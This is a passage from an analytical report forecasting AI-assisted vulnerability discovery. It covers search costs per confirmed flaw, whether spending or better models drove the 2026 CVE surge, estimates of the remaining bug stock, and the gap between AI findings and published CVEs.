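At the first company, the agent would find about 636 bugs before the improvement and 950 after it, only 1.5 times as many, because it was already finding most of them. At the second company, it would find 23 before and 196 after, or 8.4 times as many. Neither increase is close to 34-fold. With k = 1, the total could grow nearly 34-fold only if almost every bug were far too hard for the agent both before and after the improvement. If success fell more steeply with task length, the increase could be larger.

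Changing the doubling time has surprisingly little effect at the first company.

| Doubling time | Growth of the horizon over 24 months | Bugs found at the first company | Bugs found at the second company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 8 times | 1.4 times as many | 3.6 times as many |
| 4.7 months | 34 times | 1.5 times as many | 8.4 times as many |
| 4 months | 64 times | 1.5 times as many | 11.7 times as many |

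A better estimate of the doubling time would barely improve forecasts for software like the first company's. It would help a good deal for software like the second company's, though even there an eightfold difference in the final horizon produces only about a threefold difference in discoveries.

The number of attempts can matter as much as the horizon. If the first company kept the old agent and let it try each bug ten times, it would find about 950 bugs, as many as the improved agent would find with one attempt at each. The second company would find about 109 this way, compared with 196 using the improved agent once per bug. These figures assume that attempts are independent, so they overstate the benefit of repetition. In METR's tests, GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and further attempts at those would mostly be wasted.

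A new model may find many vulnerabilities in one project and few in another. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, whose code had already been well searched. Firefox had also received years of expert attention, yet Mozilla, which used Mythos Preview in its search, fixed a record 423 security issues in April 2026. The comparison is rough because Firefox is a much larger program and Mozilla's total includes flaws found in other ways. Still, a forecaster in March who expected the next model to have the same effect on both projects would have been badly wrong about at least one of them.

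## What does a finding cost, and how much searching will be paid for?

Extra attempts can find as many vulnerabilities as a better model, but somebody has to pay for them. Published prices range from $1.73 to about $100,000, mostly because they cover different things. The most useful figure for a forecast is the cost per confirmed vulnerability:

cost per confirmed vulnerability = (cost of runs + cost of checking findings) / number confirmed

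The cost of a finding includes the cost of all the runs that found nothing and of the time people spend checking false alarms. Few published figures include both.

### What DARPA's competition cost

The most detailed public accounts come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems searched real open-source programs such as curl for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models, according to *SoK*, a study of the competition (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026).

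The organisers planted 63 flaws, writing most of them by hand so that models couldn't have memorised them. A system earned points for an input that triggered a flaw, and up to three times as many for a working repair. In two thirds of the challenges, the system only had to examine a recent change to the code.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams in the final together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43, up from 37% found at the semifinal a year earlier. In the final, they also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, or 25 by Zhang, Park and colleagues' count.

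The teams in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge spent $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws that DARPA counted. DARPA also gives an average cost of about $152 per "competition task", which is easy to mistake for the cost of a vulnerability. The slides in Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* show that it is the cost of any single success: triggering a flaw, repairing one, assessing a bug report or linking related results. Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second, gives a cost of $181 per competition point.

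The $5,000 figure is high partly because seven teams paid to find many of the same flaws. Using Zhang, Park and colleagues' figures for spending and accuracy, we can do the calculation separately for each team.

| Team | Total spending | Vulnerabilities proved | Spending per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theori | $31,800 | 34 | $900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $39,800 | 41 | $1,000 |
| Trail of Bits | $39,600 | 28 | $1,400 |
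| Shellphish | $57,800 | 28 | $2,100 |
| Team Atlanta (winner) | $103,300 | 43 | $2,400 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | $75,400 | 28 | $2,700 |
| Lacrosse | $7,800 | 1 | $7,800 |

These amounts include the cost of repairs, so they overstate the cost of discovery alone. But they exclude the cost of the engineers who spent up to two years building the systems.

Only $82,000 of the $359,000 went on language models. The rest paid for ordinary computing, including fuzzing. If the models had cost a tenth as much, the total would have fallen by only about a fifth. Ordinary fuzzing could also have found many of the flaws. When Zhang, Park and colleagues ran a standard fuzzer on the same targets for up to six hours, it found 34 of the 63 flaws. The teams' systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed.

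DARPA then offered the finalists prizes for finding and fixing flaws in important software outside the competition. By March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities and earned $830,000, Cybersecurity Dive reports. DARPA therefore paid an average of $10,000 per vulnerability, but the searches may have cost the teams much more or less.

### Why the successful run is the wrong price

The run in which Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw cost under $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight. The whole search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. If the search had found nothing else, that flaw would have cost about 400 times as much as the successful run.

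If the lesser findings brought the total to 50, the cost was about $400 per finding before anyone checked them. A search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000, but Carlini and colleagues don't say how many vulnerabilities it found, so we can't calculate the cost of each.

When the success rate is known, the correction is simple:

average cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

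One of the cheapest results on record comes from AISI, which gave GPT-5.5 a puzzle that took a human expert about 12 hours. The model worked out how an unfamiliar virtual machine operated and recovered a password in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, at a cost of $1.73, according to *Open AI GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos on Cyber Hacking*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5's average success rate on AISI's hardest set of tasks was 71.4%. If that rate applied to this puzzle and every attempt cost the same, a solution would cost $2.42 on average.

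That is still extremely cheap, but finding a vulnerability in real software also means paying for searches that find nothing. The puzzle was certain to have a solution, whereas most of the places an agent looks in real software contain no serious flaw. On a longer task, a simulated attack on a company network, GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 2 of 10 attempts, so each success cost as much as five attempts.

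Some discoveries cost far more. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, cost roughly $100,000 in model usage. A result on the AES cipher cost about the same. Neither figure includes the pay of the researchers, one of whom worked with the model on HAWK over a week. Both discoveries concern the mathematics of cryptography, so they may add nothing to the CVE count. Neither $100,000 nor $1.73 is a good estimate of what a typical vulnerability costs to find.

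### When checking costs more than searching

Suppose a company pays for a thousand runs at $20 each and gets 100 findings. An engineer checks each finding for $500 and confirms 50 of them. The company has spent $70,000, or $1,400 per confirmed vulnerability. The table shows how that cost changes if one or two of these numbers improve.

| Change | Runs | Checking | Cost per confirmed vulnerability |
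|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $50,000 | $1,400 |
| Runs are ten times cheaper | $2,000 | $50,000 | $1,040 |
| False alarms fall from 50 to 10 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $1,000 |
| Checking is ten times cheaper | $20,000 | $5,000 | $500 |
| Runs and checking are both ten times cheaper | $2,000 | $5,000 | $140 |

Cutting the cost of runs tenfold lowers the cost of a finding by only about a quarter, because most of the money goes to checking. Cutting false alarms from 50 to 10 saves slightly more. So the main advantages Epoch AI sees in Mythos Preview's discovery of vulnerabilities could be worth a lot even if the model finds few flaws that earlier models would have missed.

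The company might also spend its savings on more searching. With the same $70,000 and runs at $2, it could pay for about 1,350 runs, check everything they produced and confirm 67 vulnerabilities instead of 50. If it kept spending $20,000 on runs, it could get up to 1,000 findings but could afford to check only 100. The figures of 67 and 1,000 assume that extra runs keep finding new flaws, which becomes less likely as a search goes on. Cheaper models can therefore increase findings tenfold without adding many confirmed vulnerabilities.

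Memory errors cost less to check than flaws in an application's own rules, such as its permissions, because a standard tool can detect memory errors automatically. Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found with Claude Opus 4.6, and all were real. Cheaper models should therefore increase confirmed memory errors more than confirmed permission flaws.

Even memory errors require some human work. Anthropic hired security contractors to validate each report before sending it to maintainers. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that the contractors' results don't show how many false alarms Mythos Preview produces before any filtering. Without that number, we can't calculate the model's full cost per confirmed vulnerability.

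A search can also find real flaws that aren't worth the money. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that companies might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on tokens without realising it and learn very little from the bugs they find. Brunson's firm makes a free tool that competes with the AI companies' products, but anyone who starts a large search without a budget runs this risk.

### Did better models or more searching cause the surge?

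Models improved in 2026, but people also spent much more on using them. Epoch AI argues that the rise in CVEs is therefore poor evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding vulnerabilities. Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in free usage, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much usage.

The scale of the spending makes this plausible. At the OpenBSD search's average of $20 a run, $100 million in credits would pay for five million runs. If Glasswing's partners had used exactly that amount to find the project's 129,000 verified flaws, they would have spent about $775 on each.

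Results from the partners don't separate the two causes. Anthropic reported that after one month the partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical vulnerabilities, and that several were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Both figures measure findings over time, but to compare models we would need findings per dollar or per run.

In one test, Carlini and colleagues held the number of runs constant by starting each model once at each of roughly 7,000 places in open-source programs. Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two least serious grades, and Mythos Preview caused 595, a little more than twice as many. If a run with Mythos Preview cost more than about two and a half times as much as a run with either older model, the older models would have caused more of these crashes per dollar.

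The security company AISLE makes a stronger case against Mythos Preview's importance. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving eight small or cheap models the piece of FreeBSD code that contained one of the best-known flaws Anthropic had found. All eight spotted the flaw, including a model that costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of the eight fully explained it. Fort concludes that the system around a model matters more than the model, though AISLE sells such a system.

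However, Fort told the models where to look. Checking one function is much easier than finding it among thousands, and Fort acknowledges that the experiments didn't test a full search. In *Needles and haystacks*, Boberg came closer to a full search by giving five models the whole file and asking them to find the vulnerability. Boberg's employer, the security company Semgrep, says in *Mythos* that the results show how few models can find these flaws without very strong hints.

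False alarms make it expensive to search a whole program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which is flawed. A model that always recognises the flaw but wrongly flags 5% of the sound functions would raise about 500 false alarms. If each took $500 to check, finding that one vulnerability would cost about $250,000. Fort later gave six models a repaired version of the FreeBSD code three times each. Only one model recognised it as safe every time, and three reported a flaw every time. Boberg notes that running a cheap model ten times can still make financial sense if each run costs a tenth as much, but this works only if the extra runs don't add too many false alarms.

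Still, some evidence suggests that Mythos Preview wasn't essential. Vidoc Security, another vendor, says public models reproduced or made useful progress on several of Anthropic's findings. According to Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, AISLE found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished searching it. In curl, earlier AI tools had led to more fixes than Mythos Preview did, though Stenberg (2026) says in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that this was natural because the first tools had more and easier bugs to find.

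The best model can also depend on the type of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* tested flaws that let one user reach another's data by changing an identifier. Mythos ranked 15th of 17 by the share of known flaws it found. A model that anyone can download did better for $4.29 a run. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Semgrep graded Mythos differently and set it up to look for many other types of flaw too.

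More searching probably accounts for most of the growth in 2026. Only selected organisations had access to Mythos Preview in the spring, yet private reports to GitHub rose more than fivefold between January and May, so most of the people sending them must have used other tools. Between June and September, the CVE count nearly doubled while the discovery score of Anthropic's best models hardly changed.

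Spending and model ability are still connected, because people pay for searches when they expect them to work. Carlini and colleagues' results with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview gave people a reason to search with any model. But if the number of vulnerabilities found depends on spending, it can fall when free credits run out, even if the models are as capable as before.

### What would it cost to keep going?

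If AI now helps find about 11,000 published CVEs a month, then at $1,400 each they cost about $185 million a year. At the DARPA competition's figure of $5,000, they would cost $660 million. The true cost could be higher, since many confirmed vulnerabilities never become published CVEs. Anthropic's offer to Glasswing alone would cover more than half of the $185 million, so doubling the searching looks affordable.

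Searching can also cost less than paying outsiders to report bugs. DARPA notes that rewards for reporting a bug range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. A company that would pay an outsider $10,000 for a serious flaw has a good reason to spend $1,400 finding it first, though many of the flaws it finds will be minor.

The number of confirmed vulnerabilities is total spending divided by the cost of each. If spending doubles and the cost per vulnerability falls from $1,400 to $1,040, the number rises 2.7-fold. Most of that increase comes from the larger budget, even though reaching $1,040 requires runs to become ten times cheaper.

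Factors other than price also limit how much organisations use AI to search for vulnerabilities. Theori, which came third in DARPA's competition, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some organisations thought their own staff were sufficient, and others couldn't get permission to use AI. Lower prices won't quickly change either of these, so the software these organisations run may contribute few CVEs in 2027 even if it has many flaws.

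### Prices, free access and withheld models

Falling token prices increase the number of vulnerabilities AI finds. Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5 matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench within about three months, and its discovery score was slightly higher. Published CVEs should rise by much less than prices fall, unless checking findings gets cheaper too.

Free access also raises the number of vulnerabilities found. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's Daybreak programme adds to the money that Glasswing provides, and Anthropic searches open-source software at its own expense. Free searches matter most for volunteer projects that would never have bought one. But according to Fort, Anthropic's original commitment included up to $100 million in usage credits and only $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Free scanning could therefore increase findings much faster than volunteers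 can deal with them.

Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, are about 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity tasks. If that gap holds, people in December 2026 will be able to download models about as capable as the best closed models from May to August that year. This pushes the count up, because researchers who can't get into an access programme only have to wait a few months for a similar model. Attackers benefit too, but the flaws they find don't enter the CVE catalogue until somebody reports them or notices an attack.

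Developers of open-weight models can limit this effect by changing what they train the models on. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%. The removal cut the odds of success by more than half, but they were still nearly nine times the predecessor's. The release therefore probably raises the number of vulnerabilities found, though slightly less than the full-strength model would have.

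Anthropic's pause should have the opposite effect. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced in November 2026 that Anthropic had stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Independent researchers will have to keep using older models or switch to other developers' models, which should reduce discoveries in early 2027, especially of flaws that only the newest models can find. The reduction will probably be small, because researchers can still run existing models more often, and Anthropic's last few models found flaws at almost the same rate in the company's own tests. A long pause would matter more if other leading companies joined it, because open-weight models would then have time to catch up with the strongest models on general sale, though not with the ones held back.

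## Will the supply of undiscovered bugs run out?

The supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities, or bug stock, probably won't run out for software as a whole by the end of 2028, although a few heavily searched programs may run short of flaws that current models can find. We can't count the bug stock directly, so we can only estimate it from how quickly discoveries slow down and how often different people find the same flaw.

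### How the stock changes

Programmers add to the bug stock when they write flawed code. Searchers reduce it by finding flaws, and programmers also remove some by accident when they delete or rewrite old code. From one month to the next:

new stock = old stock + flaws added − flaws found − flaws removed by accident

A flaw leaves the stock when somebody finds it, but it stays in the software until somebody fixes it.

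Suppose the world's software contains 100,000 undiscovered flaws, programmers add 1,000 a month, and searchers find 1% of the stock each month. The stock then stays at 100,000, ignoring flaws removed by accident. If AI lets searchers find 5% a month instead, discoveries jump to 5,000 a month, then fall to about 3,200 after a year and 2,200 after two years as the stock shrinks. Eventually they return to 1,000 a month, because searchers can't keep finding more flaws than programmers add. The rate of discovery over the next two years therefore depends mostly on the size of the current stock, although the long-run rate depends on new code.

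Extra searching can hide the decline. If searchers in this example double their share to 10% after the first year, discoveries rise to 6,300 a month, even though the stock has shrunk by more than a third. A rising CVE count is therefore poor evidence that plenty of bugs remain.

### Are vulnerabilities sparse or dense?

Security researchers have disagreed for more than twenty years about how many undiscovered vulnerabilities software contains. If vulnerabilities are sparse, each fix makes a program noticeably safer and the next flaw harder to find, but if they are dense, a fix makes almost no difference because a searcher will soon find another.

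Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, checked whether discoveries slow down as a program ages. He used the May 2003 edition of the database that later became the National Vulnerability Database to follow four operating systems, each with between 39 and 111 known flaws: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None showed a statistically significant fall in the rate of discovery. He also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear fall only for 1999.

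Rescorla concluded that he couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery, which is weaker than showing that the rate was constant. With so few flaws per program, a moderate decline could easily have gone unnoticed. The blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) summarised the result as "little if any depletion" and added a rule of thumb that commercial software has about one serious security bug per 3,000 lines of code.

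In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter came to the opposite conclusion about OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. They thought Rescorla's database was too unreliable about when flaws had entered the software, so they traced 140 flaws through the code's history. Of these, 87 were already present in May 1998, when the study period began. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the 7.5-year period to 28 in the second.

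Ozment and Schechter then tried seven statistical models of how discoveries slow down. The only one that fitted well implied that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws by late 2005, which would mean about 129 old flaws in total, with 42 still to find. The 1998 version had 10.1 million lines of code, so the rule of thumb from Freedom to Tinker would predict about 3,400 flaws, roughly 26 times as many.

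The lower estimate is probably too low, even for such a carefully written system. Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were searching, so reports may have fallen partly because fewer people were looking. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, later found that at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, the number of people fixing vulnerabilities changed in proportion to the number of fixes. The estimate also leaves out flaws that nobody could have found with the methods of the time. The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in 2026 was already in OpenBSD while Ozment and Schechter were collecting their data.

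In a longer study, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD for 22 years and Firefox for nine, up to 2020, and found that both became less vulnerable. Yet in 2026 Mozilla fixed a record number of Firefox security bugs in one month, so the earlier decline was also a poor guide to what AI would find.

### How often do two searchers find the same flaw?

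Rediscovery rates are another clue to the size of the stock of undiscovered bugs. If two people search the same small set of flaws, they should often find the same ones. Ablon and Bogart studied 207 exploits that a private research group had collected over 14 years, and measured how many of the flaws the group kept secret were later found and disclosed by somebody else. The typical figure was 0.87% over 90 days and 5.7% over a year, rising to 40% over all 14 years. On average, a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years.

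This seems to suggest that vulnerabilities are dense, but Ablon's slides give another possible explanation, which is that the flaws may be hard to find. Even a program with ten flaws would have a low rate of rediscovery if each took an expert a year to find. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* adds that the dataset is small and possibly unusual, and that it measures public disclosure, so it would miss cases where two groups secretly knew about the same flaw.

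The rediscovery rate also depends on which flaws researchers study. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* reports that 15% to 20% of the vulnerabilities in a dataset that includes Chrome and Android flaws were found independently at least twice within a year, about three times RAND's figure.

AI agents seem to overlap more than this. The five agents in the MobileCybench tests, for example, often found the same flaws. A comment on Hacker News quotes OpenAI as saying that its Codex Security tool independently identified the code patterns behind four of six recently fixed flaws in dnsmasq, a small networking program. Six flaws are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is consistent with greater overlap. Models with similar training may be searching a much smaller set of flaws than all those that exist.

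### Estimating the total from two scans

Ecologists estimate the size of a fish population from the overlap between two catches. They mark the fish in the first catch, put them back and count how many turn up in the second. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for bugs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) develops the broader comparison between testing software and discovering species.

Suppose one scan of a program finds 100 bugs and a second, independent scan finds 80, with 40 in common. The second scan found 40% of the bugs that the first scan had found. If it also found 40% of all the bugs in the program, there must be 200 in total:

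estimated total = (bugs in first scan × bugs in second scan) / bugs in both = (100 × 80) / 40 = 200

The two scans have found 140 distinct bugs between them, so about 60 remain.

The estimate is too low if both scanners tend to find the same bugs. Suppose the program has 40 obvious bugs, which both scanners always find, and 1,000 subtle ones, of which the first scanner finds 60 and the second finds 40. Both would find all the obvious bugs and, by chance, the same two or three subtle ones. The formula would then give about 190 bugs, when the true total is 1,040. The estimate is too high if the scanners specialise in different types of bug, because their findings overlap less than those of independent scanners would.

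Two AI models are likely to favour the same bugs, so this method gives roughly a lower bound on how many there are in total. It is still useful for estimating how many bugs remain within reach of current models, which matters more for a 2027 forecast than the total. Comparing a model's finds with those of a fuzzer or a human expert would give a better estimate of the total.

### Does more searching keep paying off?

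Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how quickly extra computing power stops producing new discoveries. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. To calculate what more machines would have found, they sped up the recorded results, assuming that twice as many machines would make each discovery in half the time.

Twice the machines found the same bugs twice as fast, but finding new bugs was much more expensive. Each doubling of the number of machines added only about the same number of new discoveries as the previous doubling:

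extra discoveries ≈ c × log2(new number of machines / old number of machines)

Here c is the number of discoveries per doubling, which differs between programs. Böhme and Falk give the example of a company that finds five new critical bugs by using 100 times as many machines. Once it has fixed those, finding another five would take at least another hundredfold increase in machines.

This happens because bugs vary greatly in how hard they are to find. Suppose a program has ten bugs that each take about one day of machine time to find, ten that take two days, ten that take four days, and so on. One day of searching finds ten bugs and two days find 20, but finding 100 takes 512 days. The direct evidence for vulnerabilities is limited because it comes from 25 programs with one known vulnerability each. Most of the other measurements are of how much of a program's code the fuzzer reached.

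A language model run repeatedly with the same instructions should show similar diminishing returns, because some flaws are much easier for it to find than others. But Böhme and Falk's result covers only fuzzers that choose inputs at random. An agent that works through a program file by file and keeps notes wastes less effort finding the same flaws again, so its returns may fall more slowly at first.

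A better model also makes bugs easier to find. One security researcher told Böhme and Falk that better fuzzing techniques could cut the cost of a discovery "by orders of magnitude". By analyzing the code, a model can find flaws that random inputs would almost never trigger. In the example above, a model that makes every bug eight times cheaper to find has the same effect as doubling the budget three times, so it finds 30 more bugs for the same money. Discoveries then slow down again until the next improvement.

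If bug difficulty follows this pattern, even exponential progress in AI would uncover bugs in any one program at only a steady rate. The total could grow rapidly only if AI searched more programs or programmers added flaws faster.

### Firefox after the big search

Firefox is the best public example of AI models searching the same large program repeatedly. Mozilla used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 of the security bugs it fixed in version 148. An early version of Mythos Preview then found 271 bugs that Mozilla fixed in version 150, released in April 2026, according to Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox bugs that month, almost 20 times its 2025 monthly average of 21.5, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026).

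| Firefox release | Count | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| 148 (early 2026) | 22 | Bugs found with Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 150 (April 2026) | 271 | Bugs found with Mythos Preview |
| 159 (27 October 2026) | 167 | All CVEs fixed, however people found them |

The figure for version 159 comes from Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). The fall from 271 to 167 does not necessarily mean that bugs are running out, because Mozilla has released Firefox versions more often since September, leaving less time for fixes to accumulate in each one. If version 159 contained two weeks of work, Mozilla was fixing about 84 flaws a week, not far below April's average of 99. The rate would be only 42 a week if it contained four weeks of work, a substantial fall from April.

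Mozilla has also stopped grouping many of the memory errors its own staff find under one CVE number, and now publishes a separate advisory for each bug. The old grouping probably explains why, as Brinkmann (2026) noted, the public list for version 150 looked no longer than usual. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) say in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla made the change because the CVE rules may change. CVE counts alone would therefore show a large rise from version 150 to version 159, even if Mozilla had fixed fewer bugs. If the rules do change, other companies' counts could jump for the same reason.

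Either way, Firefox has not run out of bugs. Six months after the April search, one release still contained nearly eight times as many fixes as an average month in 2025. In November, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). That is fewer than the 271 that Mythos Preview found, as one would expect if the easier bugs were gone. But OpenAI may have searched less, and some of the 81 may have been in code written since April.

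### Curl and OpenSSL

The strongest sign that undiscovered bugs could run out comes from curl. Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability there, of low severity, after other AI tools had searched the code. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that Mythos Preview found more advanced issues than earlier tools had. Epoch AI interprets this to mean that earlier models had already found everything Mythos Preview could have found in curl.

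That may be true of one scan by one model, but curl had not run out of bugs. Its maintainers were still receiving many reports of minor flaws in October. A later model or a different type of search could also find flaws that Mythos Preview missed.

Experts and fuzzers had searched OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, intensively since the Heartbleed flaw was discovered in 2014. In January 2026, OpenSSL's developers disclosed 12 more vulnerabilities, all of which AISLE had found with its AI system. If the earlier searches had found nearly all of OpenSSL's flaws, a new searcher should not have found that many at once.

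AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that different search systems find different flaws, and that each new model makes more of them findable. AISLE sells one of these systems, but its results in OpenSSL, and in FreeBSD after Anthropic had searched it, support the argument. The result in curl mostly shows that similar tools can run out of bugs they are able to find, at least for a while.

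### The Linux kernel results at Black Hat

Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University presented some of the best evidence against an early decline at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. According to WeLiveSecurity (2026), a blog run by the security company ESET, Shoshitaishvili and his students searched the Linux kernel with older GPT models and found about 300 vulnerabilities, compared with the 479 that Mythos had reportedly found. The students raised their total to about 600 by improving the way their models worked through the code, then to about 1,000 by training the models on the characteristics of known vulnerabilities.

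The students more than tripled their total without waiting for a new generation of models. They found flaws faster than they could report them, so they had not run out of kernel flaws to find. But the summary doesn't include how much they spent at each stage or how many of the 1,000 flaws kernel developers have confirmed. Some of the rise could be due to more searching.

The overlap between the two sets of flaws would help estimate how many the kernel contains. If the students' 1,000 flaws included 240 of Mythos's 479, capture-recapture estimation would suggest a total of about 2,000, and if they included only 48, about 10,000. Either estimate could be too low, because both searches used language models and may have tended to find the same flaws.

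The same ESET blog post suggests that discoveries may be heading for a peak, followed by a calmer period once AI has searched most existing software. This is the writer's speculation, not a result from the conference. The reasoning is sound in the long run, as the stock calculation shows, but the post gives no date or estimate of how many bugs remain. The kernel results suggest that the peak is not close.

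### Will new code replace the bugs that AI removes?

AI also helps people write software, so it may be refilling the stock while it empties it. The number of new flaws is the amount of new code multiplied by the number of flaws per line:

flaws added = lines written × flaws per line

At one serious flaw per 3,000 lines, a company that writes a million lines a year adds about 333 flaws. If AI lets it write three million lines of the same quality, it adds 1,000. If models also check the code and remove 80% of the flaws before release, it adds 200. Safer code can therefore offset greater volume, so a forecaster needs to know both how much code is written and how many flaws per line remain at release.

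We have good evidence for neither. Grimes had no firm figures for how fast the amount of code is growing. The essay *AI Bends the Vulnerability Curve* predicts that new vulnerabilities will first rise with the volume of code, then fall sharply within one to two years as agents learn to test and repair their own work. It offers no data, and the author admits that the prediction is partly a hope. Researchers could test the idea by taking human and AI code written for the same purpose, searching both with the same tools and budget, and comparing the number of confirmed flaws per thousand lines.

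Much of the new code may have little effect on the CVE count. Help Net Security notes that AI assistants create throwaway applications whose flaws never enter any vulnerability catalogue. A small business might use such a program for a month and never publish it. Its flaws can still harm the business, but a CVE forecast should leave them out.

Old code will probably supply most of the discoveries through 2028. In Ozment and Schechter's study, at least 61% of OpenBSD's code had not changed after 7.5 years, and 62% of the reported vulnerabilities had been there since the start of that period. AI could make the share of new code grow faster than it did then, but it can't quickly replace all the software people already use.

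Neglected programs are another reason to expect total discoveries to keep rising, even as individual programs run out of easy bugs. Scanning a program for the first time can expose existing flaws that nobody was looking for. Böhme and Falk found that fuzzing a program for the first time finds most of the vulnerabilities in it with relatively little computing power. The same is probably true of AI, so searchers who reach diminishing returns in Firefox can get better results from router software or a small WordPress plugin.

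Fixes can also introduce new vulnerabilities, but probably too few to stop the stock of undiscovered ones from shrinking. In open-source software, about 7% of past security fixes failed to remove the whole vulnerability, and nearly 5% harmed the program in some way. Even if every harmful fix created a new vulnerability, 100 fixes would add only about five. The share of harmful fixes could rise if volunteers start accepting AI-written fixes that they haven't had time to read.

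Checking code before release should have a larger effect because it reduces the number of flaws that reach users and get CVE numbers. If most large software companies adopt it in 2027, the CVE count could start to fall even though models are finding more flaws than ever.

### What would depletion look like?

A fall in the monthly CVE count would not be enough. Help Net Security points out that published counts often dip because people are on holiday or ill. Free credits for AI searches could also end, or companies could start catching flaws before release. Other measurements would help to separate these causes:

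- **Discoveries per run.** If the same model with the same instructions and budget finds fewer new flaws in a program each quarter, the flaws within its reach are running out. Using an older model for this test avoids confusing depletion with progress in AI.
- **Duplicate reports.** If independent searchers increasingly report the same flaws, they are probably searching a shrinking set.
- **The age of flaws.** If most newly found flaws are in code less than a year old, searchers have probably found most of the older ones they can.
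- **The effect of new models.** If each stronger model adds fewer flaws in well-searched programs than the last one did, better tools are no longer making up for the shrinking stock.

These signs could appear in browsers and major open-source libraries during 2027, because people have already searched that code several times with strong models. For the whole CVE catalogue, the timing depends on how many flaws current methods could find. The table starts from 11,000 AI-assisted CVEs a month, the central estimate for late 2026, and assumes constant search effort, no new code, and no delay between finding a flaw and publishing it.

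| Flaws within reach today | Discoveries a month after one year | Discoveries a month after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 5,600 | 2,800 |
| 500,000 | 8,400 | 6,400 |
| 2,000,000 | 10,300 | 9,600 |

The decline would be obvious by late 2027 with a stock of 200,000, but with two million it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation even at the end of 2028. The smallest figure looks too low, because Project Glasswing alone had verified at least 129,000 flaws, and its partners searched only a fraction of the world's software. But many of those flaws may never get CVE numbers, so the comparison is rough.

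More effort would postpone the decline and then make it steeper. If 500,000 flaws were within reach and searchers doubled the share they found each month after the first year, discoveries would rise to about 16,800 a month. A year later they would be down to 9,800, below the rate at the start of the first year. New models and new code would keep adding to the flaws within reach, so a fall across the whole catalogue that is mainly due to depletion seems unlikely before the end of 2028, with perhaps a one in five chance. That probability is a judgement, and results from repeated searches of the same programs in early 2027 should change it more than another few months of CVE totals would.

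## What happens between a finding and a published vulnerability?

Most flaws that AI finds do not have a published CVE. By VulnCheck's mid-2026 count, Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, but only 126 had led to published CVEs (Infosecurity Magazine, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, 2026). By early November, Anthropic had 37,966 findings and VulnCheck had counted 442 CVEs, so the share of findings with a published CVE had risen from about 0.5% to 1.2%.

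A forecaster needs to know how many of the remaining findings are flaws waiting for a fix, which may become CVEs in 2027, and how many are false alarms, which never should.

### From report to release

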